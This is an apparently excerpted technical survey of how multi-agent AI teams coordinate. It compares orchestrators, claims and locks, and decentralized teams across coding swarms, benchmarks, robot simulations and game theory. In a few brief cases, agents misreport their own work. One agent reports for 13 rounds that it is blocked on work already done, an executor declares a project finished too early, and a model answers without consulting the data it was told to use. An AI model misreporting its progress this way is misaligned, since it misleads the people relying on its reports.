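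Self-organizing teams also sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which an agent communicated but completed nothing. Their token use rose with team size, but their speed did not. In one such team, Claude agents had already written and tested the code for 11 later subtasks, but one of them reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was still blocked on an earlier subtask. In a two-role exchange from a mixed project, a Gemini agent with nothing to do congratulated its teammate on each finished subtask and offered to "stand by and cheer them on". Messages like these made up 45% of the replies in that run.

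Fixed assignment did worse on *stragglers*, agents that take much longer than the rest. In each round, the slowest agent lagged further behind the average in a preassigned team than in a self-organizing one, especially when the work contained a long chain. In a self-organizing team, a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one hadn't started. The preassigned teams were still faster overall, so this advantage didn't make up for the self-organizing teams' conflicts and messages.

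Neither kind of team had a central controller during the work. The assigning program made its decisions once, used no tokens, and had a complete list of dependencies. The experiment therefore shows the value of dividing the work well before it starts. A language model acting as leader would have to use tokens to find the dependencies itself, but it could also move work away from a straggler.

### Cursor's browser

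Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tried several ways of organizing agents while it had them build a web browser. The engineer behind the project, Wilson Lin, described them in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and *Towards self-driving codebases*, published in January and February 2026. The designs followed roughly this order:

1. Agents with equal roles claimed work in a shared file, which an agent could change only while it held a lock. Agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got only as much done as one to three normally would, because they spent most of their time waiting.
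2. Cursor replaced the lock with *optimistic* writes. Any agent could read the file at any time, and a write failed only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts.
3. A planner laid out the whole approach, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the slowest worker held up each round, and the plan couldn't easily change along the way.
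4. The executor took over the planning and no longer waited for every worker. It now had to explore, plan, assign, review, merge and decide when to stop. It started to pause at random, do the work itself, create only a few narrow tasks and declare the project finished too early.
5. A root planner divided the project and could hand parts of it to subplanners, which could divide their parts again. Planners wrote no code. Each worker did one task on its own copy of the code, had no contact with other workers, and sent a single report to the planner that had requested the task.
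6. Cursor removed the integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it.

The final system ran for a week and saved about 1,000 sets of changes, or *commits*, per hour at its peak. Lin told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), that about 2,000 agents were running at once. Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors. Earlier, when it required every commit to be correct, one small mistake could stop all work, and many agents would try to fix it and overwrite each other's fixes.

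This sequence fits the arithmetic of locks well, but it is a company's own account, and no experiment isolated the effect of each design. Prompts and models also changed during the project, and the number of commits is a poor measure of the work's value. When Willison tried the browser in January 2026, pages were legible but had obvious faults. *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), by Software Improvement Group, which sells tools for measuring code quality, gave the code 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, placing it in the bottom 5% of systems the company sees. Willison reported in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) that another developer directed a single agent for three days and got a basic working browser in 20,000 lines, compared with the roughly 1.6 million written by Cursor's agents. The browsers differed in scope, but the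 comparison suggests that much of the swarm's output may not have been needed.

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports a better comparison that Cursor made in July 2026. An older and a newer version of the swarm each had four hours to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its manual. Both versions used the same models and had planners and workers. A hidden test suite measured their progress. In the newer version, planners had to make sure that no design question was decided in more than one part of the project, and agents recorded their decisions in shared documents. When two changes clashed, a neutral agent merged them.

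| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Older swarm | Newer swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The older swarm's 54 packages included three for SQL, the database's query language, because planners that didn't know about each other had built the same component. Cursor stopped this run early, but the newer swarm passed 80% of the tests in four hours. With another set of models, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the older one needed 64,305 lines of core code and the newer one 9,908. These results show that a hierarchy of planners can duplicate a lot of work if the planners' areas overlap. Lin changed many things at once and reports one run of each version per set of models, so the test can't show which change mattered most.

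Agents have fewer conflicts when their jobs hardly depend on each other. In Lin, Modi and colleagues' *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (April 2026), Cursor's agents had to speed up 235 separate programs for graphics chips. One planner distributed the programs among workers and reassigned work as results came in. Assignment was central but roles were not fixed, so the planner could move work away from a slow worker. The researchers didn't test a fixed division of the work for comparison.

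### A compiler without an orchestrator

Claims and locks worked much better for Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. No orchestrator assigned the work. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git rejected the second claim and that agent picked another task. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and deleted its claim.

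The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over almost 2,000 sessions and at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it relied on GCC, an existing compiler, for one early step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it generated ran more slowly than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.

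The work was easy to divide while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could fix a different one. Once nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. But compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one huge task, which left the agents with no separate tasks to claim. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

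Carlini solved this by changing the task. A new test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, which was known to work, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the files compiled by the agents' compiler, and the agents could narrow it down by giving more of those files to GCC. Different agents now found different bugs in different files. In terms of Amdahl's law, this raised the share of the work that could run in parallel.

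Random choice also helped with testing. Running every test took too long, so each agent could run its own fixed random sample of 1% or 10%. The samples overlap, but by the same reasoning as for the jobs, 16 random samples of 10% together cover $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, of the tests without any coordination.

Locking failed for Cursor's agents but worked for Carlini's. One likely reason is that Cursor's agents all needed the same file, while Carlini's each locked a separate task and rarely had to wait. Git also enforced Carlini's locks, so the agents didn't have to remember to ask for permission before every write. Carlini's test suites supplied a list of separate jobs, whereas Cursor's agents had to decide what a browser needed next. The two projects also used different models, so we can't tell from these accounts how much each difference mattered.

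Carlini's agents still had frequent merge conflicts, although they could usually resolve them. They also often reimplemented features the compiler already had, and Carlini gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates. The team had no central controller, but Carlini did much of the coordination from outside by designing the tests, changing the jobs and stepping in when the agents got stuck.

### Duplication under an orchestrator

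A central controller can cause duplicated work if it describes jobs too vaguely. In the research system that Anthropic described in 2025, the orchestrator at first gave its workers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others ran overlapping searches on 2025 supply chains. The instructions didn't define the boundaries between jobs, and the workers couldn't see each other's searches.

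Early versions also started far too many workers, sometimes 50 for a simple question. Anthropic added rough limits to the orchestrator's prompt. These were one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers for a comparison, and more than ten workers only for complex research. Even so, the multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many.

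Even with better instructions, the orchestrator waited for every worker in a group to finish before continuing, so one slow search could hold up the whole system. While it waited, it couldn't redirect a worker that was repeating another's search. Anthropic expected that letting the orchestrator and its workers run at the same time would help, but make it harder to keep their results consistent.

### Duplication on purpose

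Doing a job twice can be worthwhile in case one worker is slow. Suppose ten workers each have one job, and the team needs all ten results. Each worker takes one minute with probability 90% and ten minutes with probability 10%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is slow is 65%, so the team takes 6.9 minutes on average to finish. The team could start two copies of every job and keep the first result, or start a second copy only of jobs that are unfinished after one minute.

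| Plan | Copies started, on average | Average makespan in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each job | 10 | 6.9 |
| Two copies of each job from the start | 20 | 1.9 |
| A second copy of late jobs only | 11 | 2.4 |

Copying only the late jobs brings most of the benefit for a tenth more work. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that MapReduce, Google's system for processing large amounts of data on many machines, does this near the end of a run. Copying helps only when the worker is causing the delay. If a job is slow because it is hard, the second copy will be slow too. The team must also keep only one result, or the copies will cause another merge conflict.

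An agent on the browser project accepted a different kind of duplication to avoid waiting. It needed a JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs programs inside web pages, but other agents were still writing one. According to Lin's interview with Willison, the agent added an existing engine called QuickJS so that it could continue, and planned to remove it once the other agents' engine was ready. The browser had two engines for a while as a result.

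Duplicated work can also serve as a check. If two agents solve the same problem and each is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong only 1% of the time, provided their errors are independent. When their answers disagree, the problem needs another look. Two copies of the same model with the same information may make the same mistake, and in the worst case both are wrong 10% of the time and always agree. Cursor therefore varied its reviewers in the SQLite project. Some saw a worker's whole transcript, some only the result and some only the code, and some ran on different models. Lin found that no single kind of reviewer caught everything and suspects that the combination helped a lot to maintain quality, but didn't test the swarm without it.

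## The controller as checker and as bottleneck

Cursor's reviewers checked workers' output before it could spread through the rest of the project. A central controller is well placed to do this because every result passes through it. It can notice that two workers contradict each other, or send back an answer that doesn't fit the question. But all the workers also act on the controller's mistakes and have to wait when it is slow.

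Checking can also do harm, since a reviewer may "correct" work that was already right. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, worked out when a round of discussion makes agents more accurate, and the same arithmetic applies to a controller's review. Suppose a worker's answer is right with probability $p$. The review turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability $c$, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability $s$. The accuracy after the review is

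$$p + (1-p)c - ps$$

so the review helps only if $p$ is below $c/(c+s)$. If $c$ is 30% and $s$ is 20%, the break-even point is 60%. Workers who are right half the time improve to 55%, while workers who are right 80% of the time drop to 70%. The same controller can therefore help weak workers and hurt strong ones.

A team slows down well before its controller is busy all the time. Suppose reviews take one minute on average, results arrive at random and review times vary randomly. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a result's arrival to the end of its review as $1/(1-u)$ minutes, where $u$ is the share of the time the controller is busy. That is 2 minutes if the controller is busy half the time, 10 minutes at 90% and 100 minutes at 99%. Cursor removed its integrator because of a queue like this.

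### Five structures on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The figures here come from a later version of the paper, which covers 260 combinations of language model, structure and benchmark. The teams had three workers each:

- In independent teams, the workers never communicated, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them.
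- In centralized teams, an orchestrator divided the work and checked the results, for up to five rounds.
- In decentralized teams, the agents debated for three rounds and settled on an answer.
- Hybrid teams had an orchestrator, but the workers could also send each other some messages.

The table shows how much each team's success rate differed from the single agent's. The changes are relative, so +80.8% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

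| Task | Single agent's success | Centralized | Decentralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web search | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | −6.5% | +1.7% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

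The mean over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but it was about −15% on the five benchmarks other than financial analysis.

Records of the runs suggest that the results varied so much because some tasks were easier to divide among workers than others. In financial analysis, one worker could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. The planning tasks involved making items in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the crafting was necessary.

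Centralized teams, which used an orchestrator, did not clearly outperform decentralized teams, which used debate. Decentralized teams did better on four of the six benchmarks and centralized teams on the other two. Overall success rates were 47.7% for decentralized teams and 46.3% for centralized teams.

Kim and colleagues say that they gave single agents and teams equal amounts of computation, but their figures make this doubtful. A single agent could take at most 10 steps per task, while a centralized team's three workers could take three steps each in up to five rounds, or 45 in all. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, centralized teams 27.7 (285% more) and decentralized teams 26.1 (263% more). Kim and colleagues treat these percentages as token overheads, although they calculate them from turns. Single agents also had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralized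 teams. Since the two had almost the same success rate, the centralized teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain on financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation, while the teams did worse at planning despite it.

### What the orchestrator caught

Kim and colleagues also counted the agents' reasoning errors by type. For every type that single agents also make, centralized teams had the lowest rate or tied for the lowest.

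| Error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Omitting something established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Calculation errors that build up | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Misunderstandings between agents | None | None | 3.2% | 1.8% |

This is decent evidence that an orchestrator can catch mistakes, though agents that debated caught many too. Hybrid teams had far more misunderstandings, at 12.4%, which suggests that adding a second communication channel created new problems.

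The paper's best-known numbers are its factors for *error amplification*: 4.4 for centralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralized and 17.2 for independent ones. Kim and colleagues estimated these from the tokens in each run's records to measure how much extra work coordination failures caused. The factors are not ratios of wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often.

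Kim and colleagues then used a regression to test whether these factors helped predict success, alongside the model's general capability, the number of tools, the turn overhead and other measures. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.66), and it didn't matter significantly more on tasks with many tools. It did interact significantly with the single agent's success rate (p = 0.022). But the regression gives each structure the same amplification value on every benchmark, so it can hardly separate amplification from other differences between the structures.

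The full regression explained about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the measures of coordination added very little.

The full regression picked the best structure for 87% of the held-out configurations, but these came from the same benchmarks as those used to fit it. When Kim and colleagues tried it on web search with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it wrongly picked the hybrid team every time. These models and the 2025 models in the main tests, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now outdated.

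### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. A threshold like this is plausible, since the arithmetic of reviews implies one, but the evidence for the 45% figure is weak.

The threshold is one regression coefficient divided by another. The first is the effect of adding agents when the single agent's success rate is average. It is estimated at 0.040, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true effect could well be zero or negative. The second describes how this effect shrinks as the single agent gets better. Its p-value is 0.004 in a simple analysis, but 0.105 after correcting for the data coming from only six benchmarks. The paper's conclusion cites a p-value of 0.004 that survives this correction, but that value belongs to a third coefficient, which shows only that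 teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents.

The benchmarks for software fixes and command-line tasks seem to offer better support. On these, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases, a count the published scores give if one compares each single agent with the best of its four teams. But each score comes from only 20 tasks, with a typical margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the best of four scores will often be high by luck. An unlucky single agent also looks weak and makes its teams look good by comparison, and a lucky one does the reverse. Some of the pattern would therefore appear even if teams made no difference.

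The 45% threshold supports a loose rule that teams add less as single agents improve, at least for 2025 models on these benchmarks. It doesn't show that 45% is the right cutoff for other tasks. Even in these tests, decentralized teams outperformed a single agent that succeeded on 62.9% of office tasks, and centralized teams did worse than a single agent that succeeded on only 34.4% of command-line tasks.

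### More agents or just more attempts

A team can also do better than a single agent because it makes more attempts or does more thinking. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates these effects from the effect of communication by comparing teams with agents that never read each other's work. In the simplest comparison, one model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen.

A fair comparison needs enough answers in the vote. Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and from the second round on each reads the others' latest messages. If output makes up a fraction $r$ of the tokens in one separate answer, the debate uses as many tokens as

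$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate answers. For five agents and three rounds this is $15+40r$, or 23 answers if $r$ is a fifth. To show that communication helps, the debate must beat a vote that uses at least as many tokens. To rule out a benefit, it is enough that a vote with no more tokens does as well.

A 2025 study by Choi, Zhu and Li shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Debates among five agents gave the right answer 71.5% of the time, which was better than the 67.0% average for single answers but worse than the 74.7% for a vote on the answers the agents gave before debating. The debates also took more computation than the vote.

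Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same pattern in nine published studies. A team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these wins disappeared when the baseline was a vote or something similar. Against baselines that used a vote or had a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average, as they did in the 18 comparisons taken from Kim and colleagues. But six of the nine studies began as skeptical audits, and one study supplied more than a third of the configurations, so these averages don't show how often teams help in general.

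He also ran his own test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on multiple-choice questions where every agent had the same information. Debates reached the right answer 56.7% of the time. A vote among 16 answers was right 58.1% of the time and used fewer tokens, though the difference in accuracy could be chance. All five agents in a debate ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. Discussion before answering can therefore remove disagreement that would have prompted a controller to check again.

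In another test, each of five agents had only part of the evidence. The clues they all shared pointed to the wrong one of four candidates, and clues split among them pointed to the right one. The results were:

| Method | Correct answers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among five agents with partial evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Debate among five agents with partial evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from unrelated questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
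| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

The agents mentioned all their private clues in only 6% of cases. Nearly four fifths of their first answers named the wrong candidate, whereas random guesses would be wrong 75% of the time. A controller that collected the raw evidence would have had a large advantage over one that collected only the agents' answers, since most of those were wrong. A stronger model would probably share its clues more reliably, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current models.

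### Is orchestration only a larger budget?

Sourati, Liu and colleagues tested orchestration on more recent models in October 2026, in *Same Context, Different Agents*. The 1,514 tasks required agents to answer questions using files, databases, documents and sometimes the web. In one version, a single agent with tools did each task. In the orchestrated version, a planner gave parts of the question to specialists, and a verifier accepted each result or sent it back.

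| Models | Change in accuracy with orchestration | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | +22.8 points | 4.0 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | −5.0 points | 1.7 times |

GPT-5.5 gained the most, about 35 points. Working alone, it answered 54% of questions without looking at any data, although its instructions told it to compute the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash started from a similar accuracy (25%, compared with 21% for GPT-5.5) but gained less than a point, and it already looked at the data when working alone. Two agents with similar scores can therefore fail for different reasons, and an orchestrator may fix only one of those problems, so a threshold based only on the single agent's score is unreliable.

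Sourati and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.5 gained from orchestration only because it had a larger budget. They forced a single GPT-5.5 agent to use a tool before answering, or to make as many calls as the orchestrated team. This closed at most 37% of the gap, so the larger budget doesn't fully explain the gain for this model. The single agent typically took one action and then repeated its earlier answer. The planner helped because it asked for evidence and the specialists had to return some. Even with orchestration, GPT-5.5 reached only about 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69% alone.

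The strongest models, which already investigated carefully, lost accuracy under orchestration, partly because the verifier approved 87% of their wrong answers. The final answers also expressed less uncertainty than those of agents working alone. On some tasks, GPT-6 Astra's verifier had the opposite problem and rejected usable evidence. One question was whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Alone, the model answered correctly in four calls. Under orchestration, the verifier rejected a table because it was labeled "Fraud and Other", and after 41 calls the team reported that it couldn't determine the answer.

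Under orchestration, these models scored 11 points higher for following the expected steps, but their accuracy fell by 5 points. A designer who measured only whether the team followed a sensible process would have wrongly concluded that orchestration helped.

### Fifteen settings between the extremes

A designer can also combine central and local control. In October 2026, Peng, Lin and colleagues compared fifteen settings in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, all with the same model and five agents. At one extreme, a central planner chose workers, assigned the steps and reviewed the results. At the other, any agent that received a request could carry it out, split it or forward it to another agent. In the thirteen settings in between, a coordinator split the request into parts and randomly sent each part to either the centralized or the decentralized system. These settings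 differed in the size of the parts and in how likely each part was to go to the decentralized system.

The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, the agents kept experience from earlier training on either other tasks or the same kind of question.

| Task | Fully centralized | Best setting in between | Fully decentralized |
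|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 21.7 (20.0–23.0) | 88.7 (87.0–91.0) | 95.3 (95.0–96.0) |
| AIME (mathematics) | 61.9 (60.0–65.6) | 66.7 (65.6–67.8) | 48.1 (45.5–52.2) |
| MMLU-Pro, trained on other tasks | 66.2 (65.5–66.6) | 85.6 (85.2–86.3) | 84.1 (82.1–85.7) |
| MMLU-Pro, trained on similar questions | 70.5 (70.2–70.8) | 84.8 (84.5–85.1) | 64.3 (46.4–82.2) |
| R-Bench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8 (50.6–58.4) | 73.0 (68.4–78.0) | 55.4 (54.8–56.0) |
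| SMFR (two-investor problems) | 24.3 (22.9–25.0) | 41.1 (37.5–44.7) | 4.2 (3.2–5.2) |

A mixed setting had the best mean in five of the six cases, but only the last three are convincing. On AIME, the worst run of the best mixed setting only equaled the best centralized run. On MMLU-Pro with training on other tasks, the ranges for the mixed and decentralized settings overlap. Each mean comes from two or three runs on 90 to 168 questions, and the best of thirteen settings is more likely to have benefited from luck than either extreme.

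The gains probably have little to do with mixing the two systems. In the setting closest to full centralization, each part of a request had only a 0.02% chance of going to the decentralized system. Yet once the coordinator split each request first and combined the answers afterward, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 75.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, from 24.3% to 41.1% on SMFR and from 66.2% to 82.4% on MMLU-Pro with training on other tasks. This nominally mixed but almost entirely centralized setting also gave the best result on SMFR. On MMLU-Pro with training on other tasks, the best setting sent every part to the decentralized system. Peng and colleagues point out both cases and don't claim that mixing caused the gains.

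### A commander and a bad radio link

The bottleneck is easier to see in a robot team, because reports and orders have to travel. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) simulated four defenders guarding a region against two or four intruders for 40 seconds. Each robot could see only part of the area, and language models made the decisions. In the commander team, one defender's model assigned tasks to everyone. In the consensus team, each defender bid for tasks, and the team settled conflicts with Choi and colleagues' consensus-based auction. Independent defenders made the same kind of bids, but each took its own preferred task.

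All three teams used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model. Excluding tests with false reports, intruders got through in 32% of episodes against the commander team, 29% against independent defenders and 15% against the consensus team. The independent defenders often duplicated work. With a perfect network, at least two of them had the same task in 68% of checks, but this never happened in the consensus team.

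The commander avoided almost all duplication but rarely sent anyone to look for intruders, choosing scouting for only 16 of 39,077 assigned tasks. Because one model assigned the tasks, this weakness affected the whole team, and a given intruder was out of every defender's sight 59% of the time, compared with 41% for the consensus team.

A better commander helped. With a perfect network, intruders got through in 8 of 60 episodes under GPT-6.1 Sol and 15 of 60 under the low-cost commander, though this difference could be chance. When one defender sent false reports about an intruder's position, intruders got through in 4 episodes under GPT-6.1 Sol and 22 under the low-cost commander. The controller's quality can affect a language model team differently. In Kim and colleagues' web search tests, GPT-5 workers under a much weaker orchestrator scored 21%, and weak workers under a GPT-5 orchestrator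 scored 19%, compared with 34% for a team made up only of GPT-5 agents. Weak workers therefore lowered the score about as much as a weak orchestrator did.

Broken links hurt the commander team the most. The table shows how many percentage points each problem added to the share of episodes in which intruders got through.

| Problem | Commander | Consensus | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages lost in bursts | +10 | 0 | +8 |
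| One defender sends false reports | +12 | +5 | +3 |
| Short radio range | +18 | −2 | +12 |

Only the commander team's rise under short radio range is clearly more than chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 36 points. In that test, only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. The consensus team's network was broken more often, but a defender out of contact could still act on its own bids. When the network lost the same share of messages one at a time instead of in bursts, no team's result changed by more than 2 points.

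Decentralization may not be the only reason intrusions halved in this experiment. The consensus team's models only adjusted bids from a written formula, while the commander's model assigned tasks directly. When Ullah and colleagues let the low-cost model set the formula's weights, intruders got past the consensus team in 53% of episodes, far more often than they got past the commander. Much of the consensus team's success may therefore come from limiting what a weak model could decide. The simulation also paused while the models generated responses, so the results don't reflect delays of about two seconds per decision.

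### Larger teams and a lost controller

As a robot team grows, a central model has more reports to process. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *DynaHMRC* that central models then miss important details, even when the text fits in their context windows. Such details matter in the mixed teams the paper studies, which may include a drone, a robot arm and a wheeled robot. If the wheeled robot can't enter a bathroom to search it, for example, the job has to go to a robot that can.

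The useful size of a team also depends on the model. Kim and colleagues concluded from the number of turns their teams took that in teams of more than three or four, agents have too little capacity left for reasoning. But in their own test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and centralized teams using Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

Both robot studies also cite the risk of losing the controller as a reason to decentralize. Suppose every machine has a 5% chance of breaking down at the start of a shift, independently of the others. Ten robots that don't need a controller lose 5% of their work on average, and almost never all break down together. If they need a controller, there is a 5% chance that its failure stops the whole team, and the average loss rises to 9.75%. With a standby controller, the chance of losing both controllers is 0.25% and the average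 loss is about 5.2%. But the standby needs up-to-date information, and it won't help if the same radio failure or software bug disables both.

Robots can also choose a new controller from among themselves. In DynaHMRC, the robots describe their abilities, propose ways to divide the work and vote for a leader. The leader then suggests a plan, but each robot chooses its own actions and the group meets again from time to time. Any robot can become the leader, so the team doesn't depend on any one robot. The team still has to notice when its leader is gone, and until the next vote each robot has only the old plan and what it can see for itself.

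## Can other agents be treated as part of the environment?

A robot that has lost its leader has to plan around its teammates on its own. It could treat them as part of the environment, like shelves and fallen boxes, except that they move. One objection is that a multi-agent system is irreducible, meaning that it is more than a single agent in an environment that contains other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes a similar view, describing behaviors of the whole system that "no individual agent's design fully predicts". That is surely right, but it leaves open whether someone could predict those behaviors from all the designs together.

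The irreducibility claim mixes two ideas. One is that a team can't be merged into a single controller. *Collaborative systems and multiagent systems* (Munteanu and Sofran, 2009) describes a merger that works, in which every entity sends its perceptions to one core process and receives its actions from it, so the core process is the only agent. When messages are free, a team can be merged this way without loss. The operators in the two lights puzzle can't send messages, and they do worse than a single controller would. So the first idea is true only of teams that can't pool their information.

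The other idea is that an agent can't plan well if it treats its teammates as part of the environment. This is harder to judge, because a simple proof shows that an agent can plan well this way.

### The case for reduction

Dobrev (2012), in *The Definition of AI in Terms of Multi Agent Systems*, argues that every multi-agent world has an equivalent world with only one agent. If one program calculates how the world changes when all the agents act, and other programs calculate what every agent but one does, they can be combined into a single program that takes the remaining agent's action and returns the next state of the world. The other agents don't have to be clever or predictable, because any behavior counts as a strategy, and the program for an agent that acts randomly can use a random number generator.

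The argument also works with partial information. Suppose agent 2 follows a fixed policy $\pi_2$. Agent 1 can't see what agent 2 has observed, so agent 2's history $h_2$ has to become part of the hidden state. If agent 1 takes action $a_1$, the probability of the next state and observations is

$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \pi_2(h_2))\; O(o_1, o_2 \mid a_1, \pi_2(h_2), s')$$

and agent 2's new history is $h_2$ plus its latest action and the observation $o_2$. All of this depends only on the enlarged state $(s, h_2)$ and on $a_1$, so agent 1 faces an ordinary POMDP. Its solution is a *best response*, the policy that does best for agent 1 while agent 2's policy stays the same. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use the same construction for any number of agents and call the result an agent's "subjective environment".

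An equivalent problem may not be easier to solve. In the tiger problem, the enlarged state has 16 possible values after three rounds of listening and about two million after 20. Dobrev himself prefers multi-agent models for this reason. In a single-agent model of tic-tac-toe, an O appears on the board whenever the agent places an X, and the rules of the world have to specify where. Assuming an opponent who wants to win is simpler. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, similarly notes that robot soccer is formally a POMDP but is many orders of magnitude too large for the known methods of solving one.

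When the reduction is manageable, it can be used to plan for a whole team by improving one agent's policy at a time. In the three-step tiger problem, two agents that always listen earn −6. If agent 2 keeps listening, agent 1's best response is to listen twice and open a door only if the two sounds it hears agree, which raises the team's average reward to −0.28. Agent 2's best response is then to do the same, which raises the average to 5.19, the most that decentralized agents can earn.

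### The climbing game

This procedure can also get stuck, as in the Climb Game, which Lyu and colleagues take from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). The agents share a reward of 11 if both pick A, 7 if both pick B and 5 if both pick C. They lose 30 if one picks A and the other B, and earn 6 if agent 1 picks C and agent 2 picks B. All other pairs earn nothing.

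If both agents start at C and take turns choosing a best response, agent 2 switches to B, then agent 1 does the same, and they stop at 7 instead of reaching 11. Both choosing B is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others.

Each agent has solved its own planning problem correctly. Agent 1's environment contains a partner that plays B, and in that environment A earns −30. Better single-agent planning can't help, because both agents have to change their policies at once. Agent 1 would need to be more than about 77% sure that agent 2 was switching to A before switching too would increase its expected reward.

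Knowing the whole payoff table doesn't solve this either. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners, which learn only the value of their own actions, with joint-action learners, which learn the value of every pair of actions and count how often their partner has chosen each one. A joint-action learner can learn that both agents playing A is worth 11. But it weights that value by how often its partner has played A, so it behaves much like an independent learner.

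They had more success in a similar game when agents gave extra weight to how well an action would do if their partner matched it. In the climbing game, agents that looked only at the best possible match would both pick A. Such an agent expects its partner to look for the best pair of actions too, instead of treating the partner's behavior as a habit to work around. Looking only at the best match did badly in Claus and Boutilier's game, though, because two pairs were equally good and the agents could aim for different ones.

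### Partners that learn

So far, each agent has kept its policy fixed while the other improved its own. If both learn at the same time, each faces a *nonstationary* environment, in which the same action can earn a different reward later because the partner's policy has changed. Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, is guaranteed to find the best actions only if the environment doesn't change in this way. Stone notes that it finds the best response to a partner whose strategy is stationary.

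Learners can also be slow to adapt to each other. Suppose agent 2 has played C 100 times and then switches to B, and agent 1 predicts agent 2's next action from how often it has chosen each one. Agent 1 should move from C to B only when it estimates more than a 5/6 probability that agent 2 will play B, which takes more than 500 rounds of agent 2 playing B. Claus and Boutilier found that considering only recent rounds helped.

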